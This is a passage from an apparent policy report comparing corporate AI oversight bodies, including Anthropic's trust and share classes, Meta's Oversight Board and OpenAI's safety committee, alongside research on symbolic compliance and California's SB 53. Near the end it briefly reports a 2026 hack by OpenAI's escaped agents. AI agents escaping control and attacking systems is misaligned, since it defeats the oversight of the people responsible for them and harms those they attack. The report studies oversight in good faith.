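The prospectus made its larger change outside the trust, by creating a single Class F share that belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the filing, these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the company, hold shares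 that normally have no vote.

An impatient investor therefore has no obvious way to abolish the trust by vote, which removes the danger the founders originally had in mind. But this arrangement makes the trust much more dependent on the founders. According to Mowshowitz, they can overrule it together with the employees, who receive their own class of voting stock for certain limited matters. Rijo adds that an employee who goes to work for a rival loses this stock. A chief executive and a loyal staff also defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and at Anthropic a similar coalition now has a formal role. One can defend this, since employees who joined for the mission may protect it better than a pension fund would, but it would help little if the founders and staff were impatient too.

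Anthropic's directors also face financial pressure. According to Zinner, the company has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year. Several suppliers own non-voting shares and have contracts that set the conditions for further financing. Zinner notes that nobody has shown a supplier using those rights to influence the company. But directors who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider these payments, no matter who had elected them.

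### The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, committed the company from 2023 to pause training or release if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangerous abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves several of the strictest measures to the second group. In exchange, the company promised to report publicly on risk at regular intervals and to publish safety goals, which it does not treat as binding.

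Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. This is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because a pause would then give less careful companies the lead. But every developer can make the same argument, and a limit that applies only when everyone accepts it restrains no one in the meantime. Chris Painter of METR saw some sense in the change, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will still slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

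The trust had a small formal role in the decision. Under the earlier policy, the board had to consult the trust when approving changes, but the trustees had no veto. At the time they had chosen three of the six sitting directors, too few to outvote the others. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what the trustees had advised. They may have agreed with Kaplan, which would have been compatible with their duty to balance the mission against commercial success. There is no evidence that the trust, Anthropic's main oversight body, affected what happened to the most important safety commitment the company had made.

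### What the trust is supposed to check

Anthropic's descriptions of the trust vary with the audience. In the July announcement about Bernanke, Anthropic called it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In its prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal penalties, Anthropic says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Both statements can be true, because whoever picks the directors has an indirect check on everything they supervise. But someone who read only the announcement might well think the trustees approve models.

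The trust has one source of leverage besides elections. Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops supposes that the notice was meant to let the trust's directors try to stop a transfer they disliked. No such case has come to light, and the known uses of the trust's power are all appointments.

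The trustees rarely speak in public as a group. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first of a promised annual series, ends with a two-page commentary from them. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". The Oversight Board has set a higher standard of openness. It publishes its reasons in every major case, including its complaints about Meta, and anyone can look up Meta's replies.

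### Narrow scope, unused power

Judged by its charter, the Oversight Board is hardly an example of means–ends decoupling, because the charter promises independent decisions about important content and the board makes them. But Facebook's critics in 2018 wanted an outside check on how the company's products affected public life. The board falls well short of that standard because the ranking of posts, the advertising business and now the chatbots are mostly beyond its reach. A company can therefore avoid this kind of decoupling if it states a modest purpose, even while it lets the public assume a broader one.

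Anthropic did the reverse, giving its trust an enormous purpose but only the power to elect four people to a board that meets in private. If those directors vote as any sensible business executives would, the trust could follow its rules perfectly and make no difference to the safety of AI, which would be a very pure case of means–ends decoupling. But the trust's power could also have an effect without ever being used. Amodei may be more careful because he knows that the trust can replace most of the board that employs him. A single documented vote in which the trust's directors prevailed over the founders, or a plan that executives dropped because they expected to lose, would settle whether the trust makes a difference.

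The Oversight Board's survival is some evidence against the idea that companies close any body that becomes a burden. The board has overruled Meta repeatedly since 2021 and publicly criticised Zuckerberg's preferred policy. But each ruling affects only one post, and closing the board would have saved little because its money was already in the trust. Meta also found that it could change its most important rules without asking the board. If the board had been able to block the January 2025 changes, Meta might have closed it soon afterwards.

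The trust's survival is weaker evidence, because it is three years old and has never publicly disagreed with management. It survived the company's stock market listing, but the founders who ran the listing wanted to keep it. The trust will face a harder test if they leave. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company, and ordinary stockholders would then elect the other three directors. The trust would still hold its four seats, but the founders' votes would no longer protect it from investors.

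## What studies of other companies and of AI ethics staff found

Reporters looked closely at Google, Axon, OpenAI and the other companies described so far because they are famous or because something had gone wrong there, so their histories can't show how common decoupling is or which conditions usually go with it. Studies of hundreds of organisations are better evidence on both questions, but most concern share purchases, discrimination or pollution, where results are easier to count than in AI. Three newer studies rely mainly on interviews with people who work on AI ethics or manage products that use AI.

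### Buyback plans that companies did not carry out

A company that announces a share buyback says it will buy a certain number of its own shares. Investors usually like this because it returns cash to them and leaves managers less to spend on expansion for its own sake. The board approves the plan in writing, but the plan sets no deadline for buying, so managers can announce a large purchase and then make a small one or none.

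Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies that were under pressure from investors to show that they served shareholders. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, up from 148 in the previous five years. Each year, companies bought on average 9% of the shares their plans made available. Under earlier plans, companies had on average left more than half of the shares unbought.

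Companies carried out less of their share buyback plans when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. The pattern held after they controlled for cash flow, debt, size and share performance, but it was weaker than their discussion suggests. Companies bought back about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year for each standard deviation increase in the chief executive's power.

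Managers also seem to have learned decoupling from experience. A company carried out less of its buyback plan if it shared a director with a company that had neglected its own, or if it had earlier adopted a long-term pay plan for executives and granted few shares under it. Both effects were larger under powerful chief executives. Westphal and Zajac's earlier article on those pay plans, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), found that the first companies to adopt them were more likely to use them in earnest, while later adopters may have wanted mainly the legitimacy. If AI companies behave similarly, an ethics board that copies a rival's is more likely to be symbolic than the original.

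In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied ten years of data on more than 400 corporations. They found that share prices rose even when companies did not use the pay plans they had adopted, and that the unused plans made more substantial reforms less likely. A ceremonial ethics body may therefore do some harm if it satisfies people who would otherwise have demanded a stronger one.

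Managers may have had good reasons not to buy shares, such as a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac reply that such surprises should be unrelated to how powerful the chief executive is, which seems right. A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that buybacks do not affect a company's technical core. Managers have more reason to resist an AI safety review because it does affect that core. The closest parallel in AI is probably OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. Like the buyback announcements, the promise specified an amount but no schedule.

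### Outside pressure and executive commitment

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide what compliance required. In a study published in 1992, the sociologist Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 organisations about when they had set up equal-opportunity offices and written rules against discrimination. Those closer to government and more exposed to public scrutiny tended to act sooner. Edelman argued that because the law was vague and enforcement weak, a visible office could pass for compliance while managers kept control over hiring. Her data cover the creation of offices and rules, not who got hired, so they are better evidence of why these structures spread than of which ones were ineffective.

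Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran compared outside pressure with executives' commitment in a 1999 study of ethics programmes at large American companies. They distinguished between practices that a company can easily keep apart from its ordinary work and practices that are part of that work, such as counting ethical conduct in a manager's appraisal. Outside pressure was associated mainly with the first kind, and top executives' commitment with both. The study relied partly on companies' own descriptions of their programmes, and it can't fully settle whether committed executives build better programmes or good programmes make executives look committed.

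Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's 2010 study of American industrial plants suggests that whether outside pressure produces real change or only ceremony depends on the kind of pressure. All the plants were subject to the Clean Air Act, and some had promised the government that they would police themselves. Between 1993 and 2003, plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record to begin with. Plants chose whether to make the promise, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways not recorded in the data.

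The two studies are compatible if their results depend on how much outsiders can see. Newspaper readers can see that a company has an ethics code, but they can't check whether its plant is breaking the law, as an inspector can. Most of the pressure on AI companies in the earlier cases came from journalists, petitioners and staff, who could demand a board but had no right to inspect its work. Meta's privacy reviews and OpenAI's safety committee are exceptions, because each rests on an agreement with a government enforcer.

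Short and Toffel's finding about poor records is also discouraging. It suggests that self-regulation works worst at the companies that most need it.

### Which diversity measures changed management

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used a yearly count of outcomes, which studies of AI oversight lack. American employers above a certain size must report the race and sex of their workers to the government each year. Kalev and colleagues combined these reports for 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of personnel managers about when each workplace had adopted any of seven diversity programmes. They compared each workplace with its own past so that lasting differences between workplaces, such as an insurer and a factory, could not distort the result.

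The table shows how much the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
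| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Diversity in managers' evaluations | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

The programmes in the first three rows make a particular person or group responsible for progress, and they had the broadest benefits. Kalev and colleagues detected no benefit from training on its own. Yet 39% of the workplaces used it by 2002, while only 19% had a diversity committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. Training was more useful where somebody was also responsible for results.

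The percentages make the changes look larger than they were. In an average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from about 1.4% of managers to 1.8%. The government's "managers" category also includes every rank from lowest to highest, so the figures can't show whether anyone became an executive. And a workplace might appoint a committee just when a new director arrives who would have promoted more women anyway, which comparing the workplace with its own past does not rule out.

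Plitmann's essay *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* reviews this study alongside a 2001 article by Edelman and two colleagues. It describes the apparent failure of diversity as a central finding of such research. That conclusion is reasonable for training but too pessimistic for committees. An office that a company creates partly for show can still change who gets promoted, as long as it has a definite task and someone counts the results.

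The law mattered too. After a first discrimination lawsuit, the odds for white women rose by about 15%, with smaller gains for black women and black men. White women and black men also made gains after a government compliance review.

### Two organisations over time

A survey can show that a gap exists between policy and practice, but it can't easily show what happens to that gap later. András Tilcsik's 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country describes a gap that closed. The agency had officially adopted a new, formal method of allocating money, but its older managers kept using their own judgement. To appear to follow the method, they needed people who could operate it, and the people they hired believed in it. As these recruits gained influence and the older managers lost it, the agency began to use the method in earnest.

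In the same year, Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam described the opposite outcome at a large financial company. Its compliance programme satisfied outsiders but had little effect on how the company sold its products. Employees saw this, came to regard the programme as a façade and stopped taking its rules seriously. Misconduct in sales became routine, and when it came to light, the company lost the trust of outsiders as well.

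Each study covers a single case, so we can't tell from them how often policies adopted for show are put into practice or make employees cynical. Both outcomes depend on what employees believe, which outsiders rarely know. Tilcsik's recruits also needed years in their jobs before they had any power, and AI ethics staff have often had much less time.

### What AI ethics staff say about their work

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 such people from eight companies between February and July 2023. Twitter and Microsoft had recently dismissed their ethics teams, and several interviewees lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part.

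Few of the ethics staff described open hostility. Ali and colleagues report that product teams were generally friendly until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Companies judged product teams by growth, revenue or use, and ethics staff had no comparable number to offer. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company was expected to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but never saw evidence that strong. The same intern had three bosses in three months as the company reorganised. Such reorganisations hurt ethics staff badly because they had few formal powers and depended on knowing the right people.

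Some ethics staff responded by disguising their work. One woman said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This is sensible if it gets a fault fixed, but it fails when the more ethical product doesn't sell better.

By 2023 some companies had formal ethics reviews that product teams had to pass before release, as they did for privacy and security. Most of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had not got that far. But having a review did not necessarily give ethics staff authority. A scientist at one of these companies recalled joining a major product three months before launch and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. An engineer whose team had built a fairness measure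 into the company's standard product tests said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. This is very close to means–ends decoupling, since the company runs the test but need not change anything when the result is bad.

Ethics staff did sometimes influence products. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive uses. The product team kept the feature, which it thought would sell, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. This anonymous account is weaker evidence than Axon's public promise on facial recognition, but such a compromise is probably more typical of how ethics teams work.

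Interviewees had most success when they could point to a law. One said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. A public scandal also helped, but only for a while. Another interviewee said that without legal risk, there was "virtually no way" for a fairness project that hurt the product to go ahead. Relying on the law also led some teams to give up work on explaining AI decisions to users so they could prepare documents for regulators.

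Ahlawat and colleagues also worry that companies will shape the law they are supposed to obey. They draw on Edelman's later research, in which employers filled in the details of vague discrimination laws with their own procedures. Ari Waldman has similarly argued that, in privacy law, regulators and courts came to treat a company's paperwork as evidence that it complied. If AI law requires only a review process, the companies that already have one will largely decide what counts as a review.

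### Who takes the risk

When no procedure can stop a launch, individual employees have to raise objections themselves. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to discover a serious problem and then have to become a whistleblower without protection. Others feared that objecting would hurt their chances of promotion. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who were often the most committed to the work, and cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

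Fear also affects the evidence. Many people refused to speak to Ali and colleagues because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. This could bias the results in either direction, because unhappy staff may be keener to talk, but those with the worst stories may be the least free to tell them. Both research teams found people through LinkedIn and personal referrals, so neither sample represents the whole profession.

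Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This sample is too small to prove much, but an ethics team can hardly influence product managers who do not know it exists.

### Who could say no?

The ethics staff in these interviews thought product managers held the power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025, updated 2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs who used generative AI at work or put it into products. The managers mostly denied being gatekeepers. They said they followed standards set by their superiors, and some assumed another team had already checked the AI for problems. About 77% of those surveyed said it was unclear what "responsibility" meant in practice.

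About four in five respondents had taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common step was protecting private data (47%), while only 14% had tested a system by trying to make it misbehave. Smith and colleagues found that low-effort steps that one person could take alone depended less on the organisation. Audits and bias tests were more common where respondents reported clear incentives, and every practice was more common where they reported committed leaders, written principles or a policy on generative AI.

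Smith and colleagues write that such conditions made some practices up to 14 times more likely, which overstates the result because 14 is a ratio of odds. If 10% of people without a company policy did adversarial testing, that ratio would mean about 62% of people with a policy did it, or roughly six times as many. The study also surveyed people only once and relied on self-reports. People who test AI systems may simply be more likely to know that their employer has a policy.

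Google paid for the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to be interviewed. The conclusion that responsibility lies with senior executives does not obviously make either company look good, but it suits the product managers who supplied the evidence. It is still consistent with what ethics staff told the other two teams about needing support from senior leaders, and with Weaver, Treviño and Cochran's survey from the 1990s.

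### How far the older findings apply to AI

A diversity committee can count how many women the company promoted last year, but an AI ethics team has no comparable measure. None of the three AI studies measured whether products became less harmful. The studies are good evidence about whether companies use their ethics staff, but much weaker evidence about whether using them helps. This difference also limits how far Kalev and colleagues' encouraging result for diversity committees applies to AI ethics teams and boards. Those committees typically consisted of employees from several departments and had a clear goal and legal backing. They resemble an internal release review more than the outside boards at Google and Axon.

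The finding on powerful chief executives seems to fit AI well, since Rick Smith overrode Axon's ethics board and Mark Zuckerberg changed Meta's rules without consulting its Oversight Board. But in the buyback study, an independent board of directors served the same shareholders who had demanded the buybacks, and directors who represent shareholders might well want an AI model released sooner. Reducing a chief executive's power would then make the company more responsive to its investors, but not necessarily more careful.

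The findings also conflict somewhat on whether threats work. Plants that promised to police themselves under an explicit threat tended not to follow through, but AI ethics staff say legal risk is their best argument. Perhaps a threat works for a specific requirement, which a lawyer can check, but not for a general promise to behave well. That would also explain why the same staff found the law little help with problems it did not mention.

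Diversity programmes and AI oversight bodies differ most clearly in how long they lasted. Kalev and colleagues asked every workplace in their study whether it had dropped a programme, and found that this was rare over three decades, even for programmes with no measurable benefit, as decoupling theory predicts. Several AI oversight bodies lasted less than five years. One likely reason for the difference is that the law required or encouraged much of the diversity work. Federal contractors had to write affirmative action plans, and any employer could face a discrimination suit, while hardly any law required an AI ethics team. Many American companies did cut back their diversity programmes in the mid-2020s, after the courts and the federal government had turned against them.

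## Which features went with real influence

Kalev and colleagues used personnel records to compare diversity programmes across 708 workplaces, but only about a dozen AI oversight bodies have left enough public evidence to compare. The table covers twelve of them. It omits Meta's two responsibility teams and OpenAI's smaller teams and well-being council, which had few known powers.

| Body | Written authority | Own money | Right to publish | Access to information | Place in release process | Who could close it | Legal backing | Documented influence | Outcome |
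| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's external council | Advice only | None | General lessons only | What Google chose to show | None | Google | None | None | Closed before meeting, 2019 |
| DeepMind's safety board | Control of artificial general intelligence, reportedly | None known | None known | Unknown | None for existing products | Google and DeepMind, by not convening it | Sale agreement | None known | Met once, 2015 |
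| DeepMind's health panel | Advice only | £50,000 at first, from DeepMind | Yes | Contracts; its own experts' tests | None fixed | DeepMind | None | Changes to the Streams app | Lapsed after 2018 |
| Axon's ethics board | Advice, with a promise of consultation | Modest fees from Axon | Only on products already public | Products in development | Consulted before launch | Axon | None | Face matching kept off cameras | Nine members resigned, 2022 |
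| Twitter's outside council | Advice only | None | Members could speak publicly | Meetings with staff | None | Twitter | None | None named | Closed, 2022 |
| Twitter's ethics team | Audits and recommendations | Company budget | Yes, with Twitter's agreement | Twitter's own data | Audited products in use | Managers | None | Photo cropping, in part | All but one dismissed, 2022 |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Advice to designers | Company budget | None known | Products in development | Advice before launch | Managers | None | Bing Image Creator, on Microsoft's word | Closed, 2023 |
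| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Full control, including dismissal of the chief executive | Unknown | Yes | Incomplete, according to one director | Above it | No investor | Duty to the nonprofit's mission | A dismissal, reversed in five days | Most members replaced |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Research only | A promised fifth of computing power | Research papers | Internal | None | Managers | None | None known | Dissolved, 2024 |
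| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release | No guaranteed budget | No public report required | Chair receives what company directors receive | Before release | OpenAI, after notifying California | Agreements with two attorneys general | None known | Operating |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on single posts; advice on policy | $280 million, in a trust | Yes, and Meta must reply | What Meta provides | None for Meta's AI products | Nobody quickly; Meta could stop funding it | Charter and trust | Rules on AI-made media | Operating |
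| Anthropic's trust | Elects four of seven directors | Unknown | Short commentary in a company report | Advance notice of some actions, before the 2026 listing | None | Founders and employees together can overrule it | Special class of stock | Appointments only | Operating |

### Influence, survival and leaving

Five of these bodies influenced a product or policy, if we accept Microsoft's account of its team and give Twitter's team part of the credit for the cropping change. Of the five, only Meta's Oversight Board still exists. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have also survived, but neither has a documented effect on a product.

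Influence and survival probably depend on different things. These numbers could be read as showing that influence gets a body closed, but the circumstances give that reading only weak support. The health panel disappeared along with the division it reviewed, and Twitter dismissed its ethics team while laying off half its staff. Influence can also outlast the body, as at Axon, which kept its promise on face matching for three and a half years after the board had gone.

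The nine resignations at Axon led the company to pause its armed drone, which the board's vote had failed to do. But three resignations from Twitter's council changed no known policy, and at OpenAI the staff who threatened to leave wanted the chief executive back. People have some power over a company if losing them would be embarrassing or expensive, whatever they think about safety. They can usually use that power only once, and Axon's chief executive was promoting armed drones again within months.

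### Five features

Meta's Oversight Board is the strongest evidence that written authority gives a board influence, because Meta has to carry out its rulings on posts even when it disagrees. The OpenAI board of 2023 is the strongest evidence against this. It had more formal power than any other body in the table, but its main decision lasted five days. Written authority seems to work when obeying does the company little harm. Deleting a video, for example, won't make Meta's employees resign. The Oversight Board's broadest change, to the rules on AI-made media, came from a recommendation that Meta could reject but had to answer in public. A duty to reply may therefore give a board more influence than it appears to, though one body is limited evidence.

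The best example of a budget that went with influence is DeepMind's health panel, which hired its own experts to examine the Streams app and got a confusing button changed. The main counterexample is Axon's board, whose members received at most $15,000 a year each but still affected what the company would build. The amount probably matters less than who decides how to spend it. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team far more than either body had, but managers kept control of the chips.

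Twitter's ethics team had the right to publish, and its study of photo cropping corrected the company's earlier statement that its tests had found no bias. The health panel also published a clear warning about what Alphabet might do with DeepMind Health, but five months later DeepMind announced the unit's transfer to Google. The table counts only documented influence, which is easier to find for bodies that publish. Microsoft's team might look as effective as Twitter's if its memos were public.

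Control over its own existence is the feature most clearly associated with a body's survival. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta for years, and Meta cannot take back the money in the board's trust or rewrite its charter alone. Influence does not always accompany this control. Anthropic's trust is also hard to close, but on record it has only appointed directors. Axon's board changed the company's plans over four years, although Axon could have closed it at any time.

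The best evidence that an outside legal duty brings influence is a case not in the table. Meta could automate its privacy reviews, but its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission prevented it from abolishing them. The strongest evidence against this is OpenAI's safety committee, which has the backing of two attorneys general but is not known to have changed any decision. However, the committee has held its present powers only since October 2025, and it works in private.

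*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) mentions the legal duty of companies listed in the United States to have an audit committee, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has imposed since 2002. A listed company can appoint a weak committee, but it can't dissolve the committee after nine days and go without one. No law protects an AI ethics board in the same way.

### Would the company miss it?

*How Can We Know if You're Serious?* (2025), by Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade, proposes a way for outsiders to tell a working ethics office from a symbolic one. They define power as the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise have done. Following a 1971 theory of power inside organisations, they argue that an office has power only if it meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree:

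- It copes with uncertainty, for example by deciding whether a product with unpredictable effects is fit for release.
- The company cannot easily replace it, perhaps because nobody else has the necessary mix of ethical and technical knowledge.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments, and the company's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

A profit-making company rarely needs an ethics office this badly. Biddle and colleagues identify three situations in which it would: when customers or the public apply enough pressure, when governments do, or when people the company depends on, such as investors and hard-to-find engineers, threaten to withdraw their money or leave.

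They turn the theory into questions an investigator can ask about whether the office issues specific requirements to other teams and whether it has power. They also include questions about its budget, staff and openness to scrutiny, because an office with real power may still be too small for its task or may act on its principles only when convenient.

OpenAI's safety committee meets most of the criteria for power. It copes with uncertainty, since it judges whether a model is safe enough to release when nobody can be sure. OpenAI's own safety staff could replace its expertise, because they know the models better than its four outside directors do, but they could not replace its legal position. The committee is also central on paper, because a release without its consent could breach OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. It looks weaker on capacity, with no guaranteed budget or staff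 of its own.

Biddle and colleagues ask whether an office with the right to refuse approval has ever used that right. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, has declined to say. Biddle and colleagues think a company that advertises its ethics office has a duty to answer such questions in good faith, and that silence is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof of it. That standard seems too harsh for details that could expose a security flaw, but it is reasonable for a question that OpenAI could answer with yes or no.

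The theory explains Axon's board less well. Axon's work continued without interruption when the board collapsed, so the board was not central and, by this account, was merely performative. Yet it had persuaded the company to give up face matching. Biddle and colleagues accept that an office without power might do some good, but their example, a researcher who reconsiders after seeing the office's flyers, is a much smaller effect than the one Axon's board had.

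Their conditions are probably a better guide to survival than to influence. Google, Twitter and Microsoft all closed their ethics bodies without delaying a product. But this reasoning may be circular if the only evidence that an office was dispensable is that the company closed it. An investigator can avoid this by asking, before any closure, which projects need the office's approval.

### Advice on designing a board

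Schuett, Reuel and Carlier wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* for companies that want a board to reduce risk. They divide the problem into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources. They doubt that any one design suits every company. The first version of the paper appeared in April 2023, after the failures at Google and Axon, and a later version covers Anthropic's trust and the events at OpenAI.

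They expect a board legally outside the company to be more independent and an internal one to be better informed. The cases in the table fit this fairly well. Twitter's own researchers could work with nearly two million accounts, but managers could dismiss them in a day. The Oversight Board was safe from dismissal but learned the truth about Meta's cross-check programme from a newspaper.

They also note that a board can usually get only compensation if the company breaks its contract, whereas rights attached to a special class of stock are typically enforceable. They therefore admire the design of Anthropic's trust. The table so far gives this preference little support, because the Oversight Board depends on a contract and has far more documented influence than the trust. Enforceability may matter less than what the right covers. The trust has a firm right to choose directors, but no right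 to decide anything about a model.

One proposal is that a special committee should often choose a board's first members, because the wrong ones can destroy it. Google's council is an example of this danger. But Mustafa Suleyman picked DeepMind's first health reviewers himself, and they were quite willing to criticise the company. He had promised them the freedom to speak, and that promise may have mattered more than how he chose them.

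Schuett and colleagues regard the decision to release a model as one of the most important points at which a board can step in, but none of the best-documented influence in the table happened at that point. Axon's board acted before the company was building a face-matching product, while the health panel and Twitter's team examined products already in use. Microsoft's team did advise before a launch, but nobody outside the company knows what changed. Companies may find advice hardest to take when a product is finished and a launch date is set, or they may keep such decisions private. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check a product less carefully if they think a board will do it.

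Schuett and colleagues also suggest that the board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, who could tell it about a danger without making secrets public. They think this role is promising but delicate, since a board without the right experience could make matters worse. None of the twelve bodies is known to have had this role. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed addressed their letter to its safety committee, but by then they had lost their jobs.

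### What California requires

Most of the bodies in the table depended on promises that outsiders could not enforce. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, turns some such promises into legal duties. The full duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train AI models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made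 in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, for at most $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require a company to have an oversight body, so the consequences of closing one depend on what the company has written in its framework. If the framework requires a named panel to approve every release, closing the panel would probably count as a material change that the company has to justify publicly, and bypassing it would violate the framework. If the framework states only that "senior staff" review the risks, which is the wording a cautious lawyer would recommend, the company could drop the panel without telling anyone.

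Many companies already write this way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. The frameworks commonly used phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These standards are demanding for a young industry, and a company may do more than it has put in writing. But a company that adopted the best governance practices found among its peers would score 75%, so better wording is clearly possible.

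Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still legally unclear when a developer has broken its own framework. Even if a fine were certain, it would not deter a large developer, because the maximum for one violation is less than two years' pay for the head of preparedness OpenAI was seeking in 2025. Having to publish a reason is probably the greater deterrent. Google never fully explained why it ended its external council.

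Much of the oversight in the table would fall outside SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Biased photo cropping and police face matching fall far below that threshold. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that developers keep significant discretion over what such reports contain, both in California and under New York's nearly identical RAISE Act. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

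California's legislature could have gone further. According to an analysis for a State Assembly committee, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the amended law "foundational but limited". The law's supporters would reply that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives public officials ways to check their claims.

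The first serious test of SB 53 went badly because the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's escaped agents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A month later Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

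### Who may speak up

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague authorized to deal with it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter.

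A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff. Members of an outside board like Axon's are not employees, so these protections would not help them if they broke a confidentiality agreement. The list of people to whom an employee may report does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

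These rules could indirectly make it riskier for a company to close a safety team. After the team is dissolved, people still know what it found, and some of them can now take those findings to the attorney general with legal protection. But they need to know of a grave danger or a breach of the law, and the closure alone is neither.

### What the European Union requires

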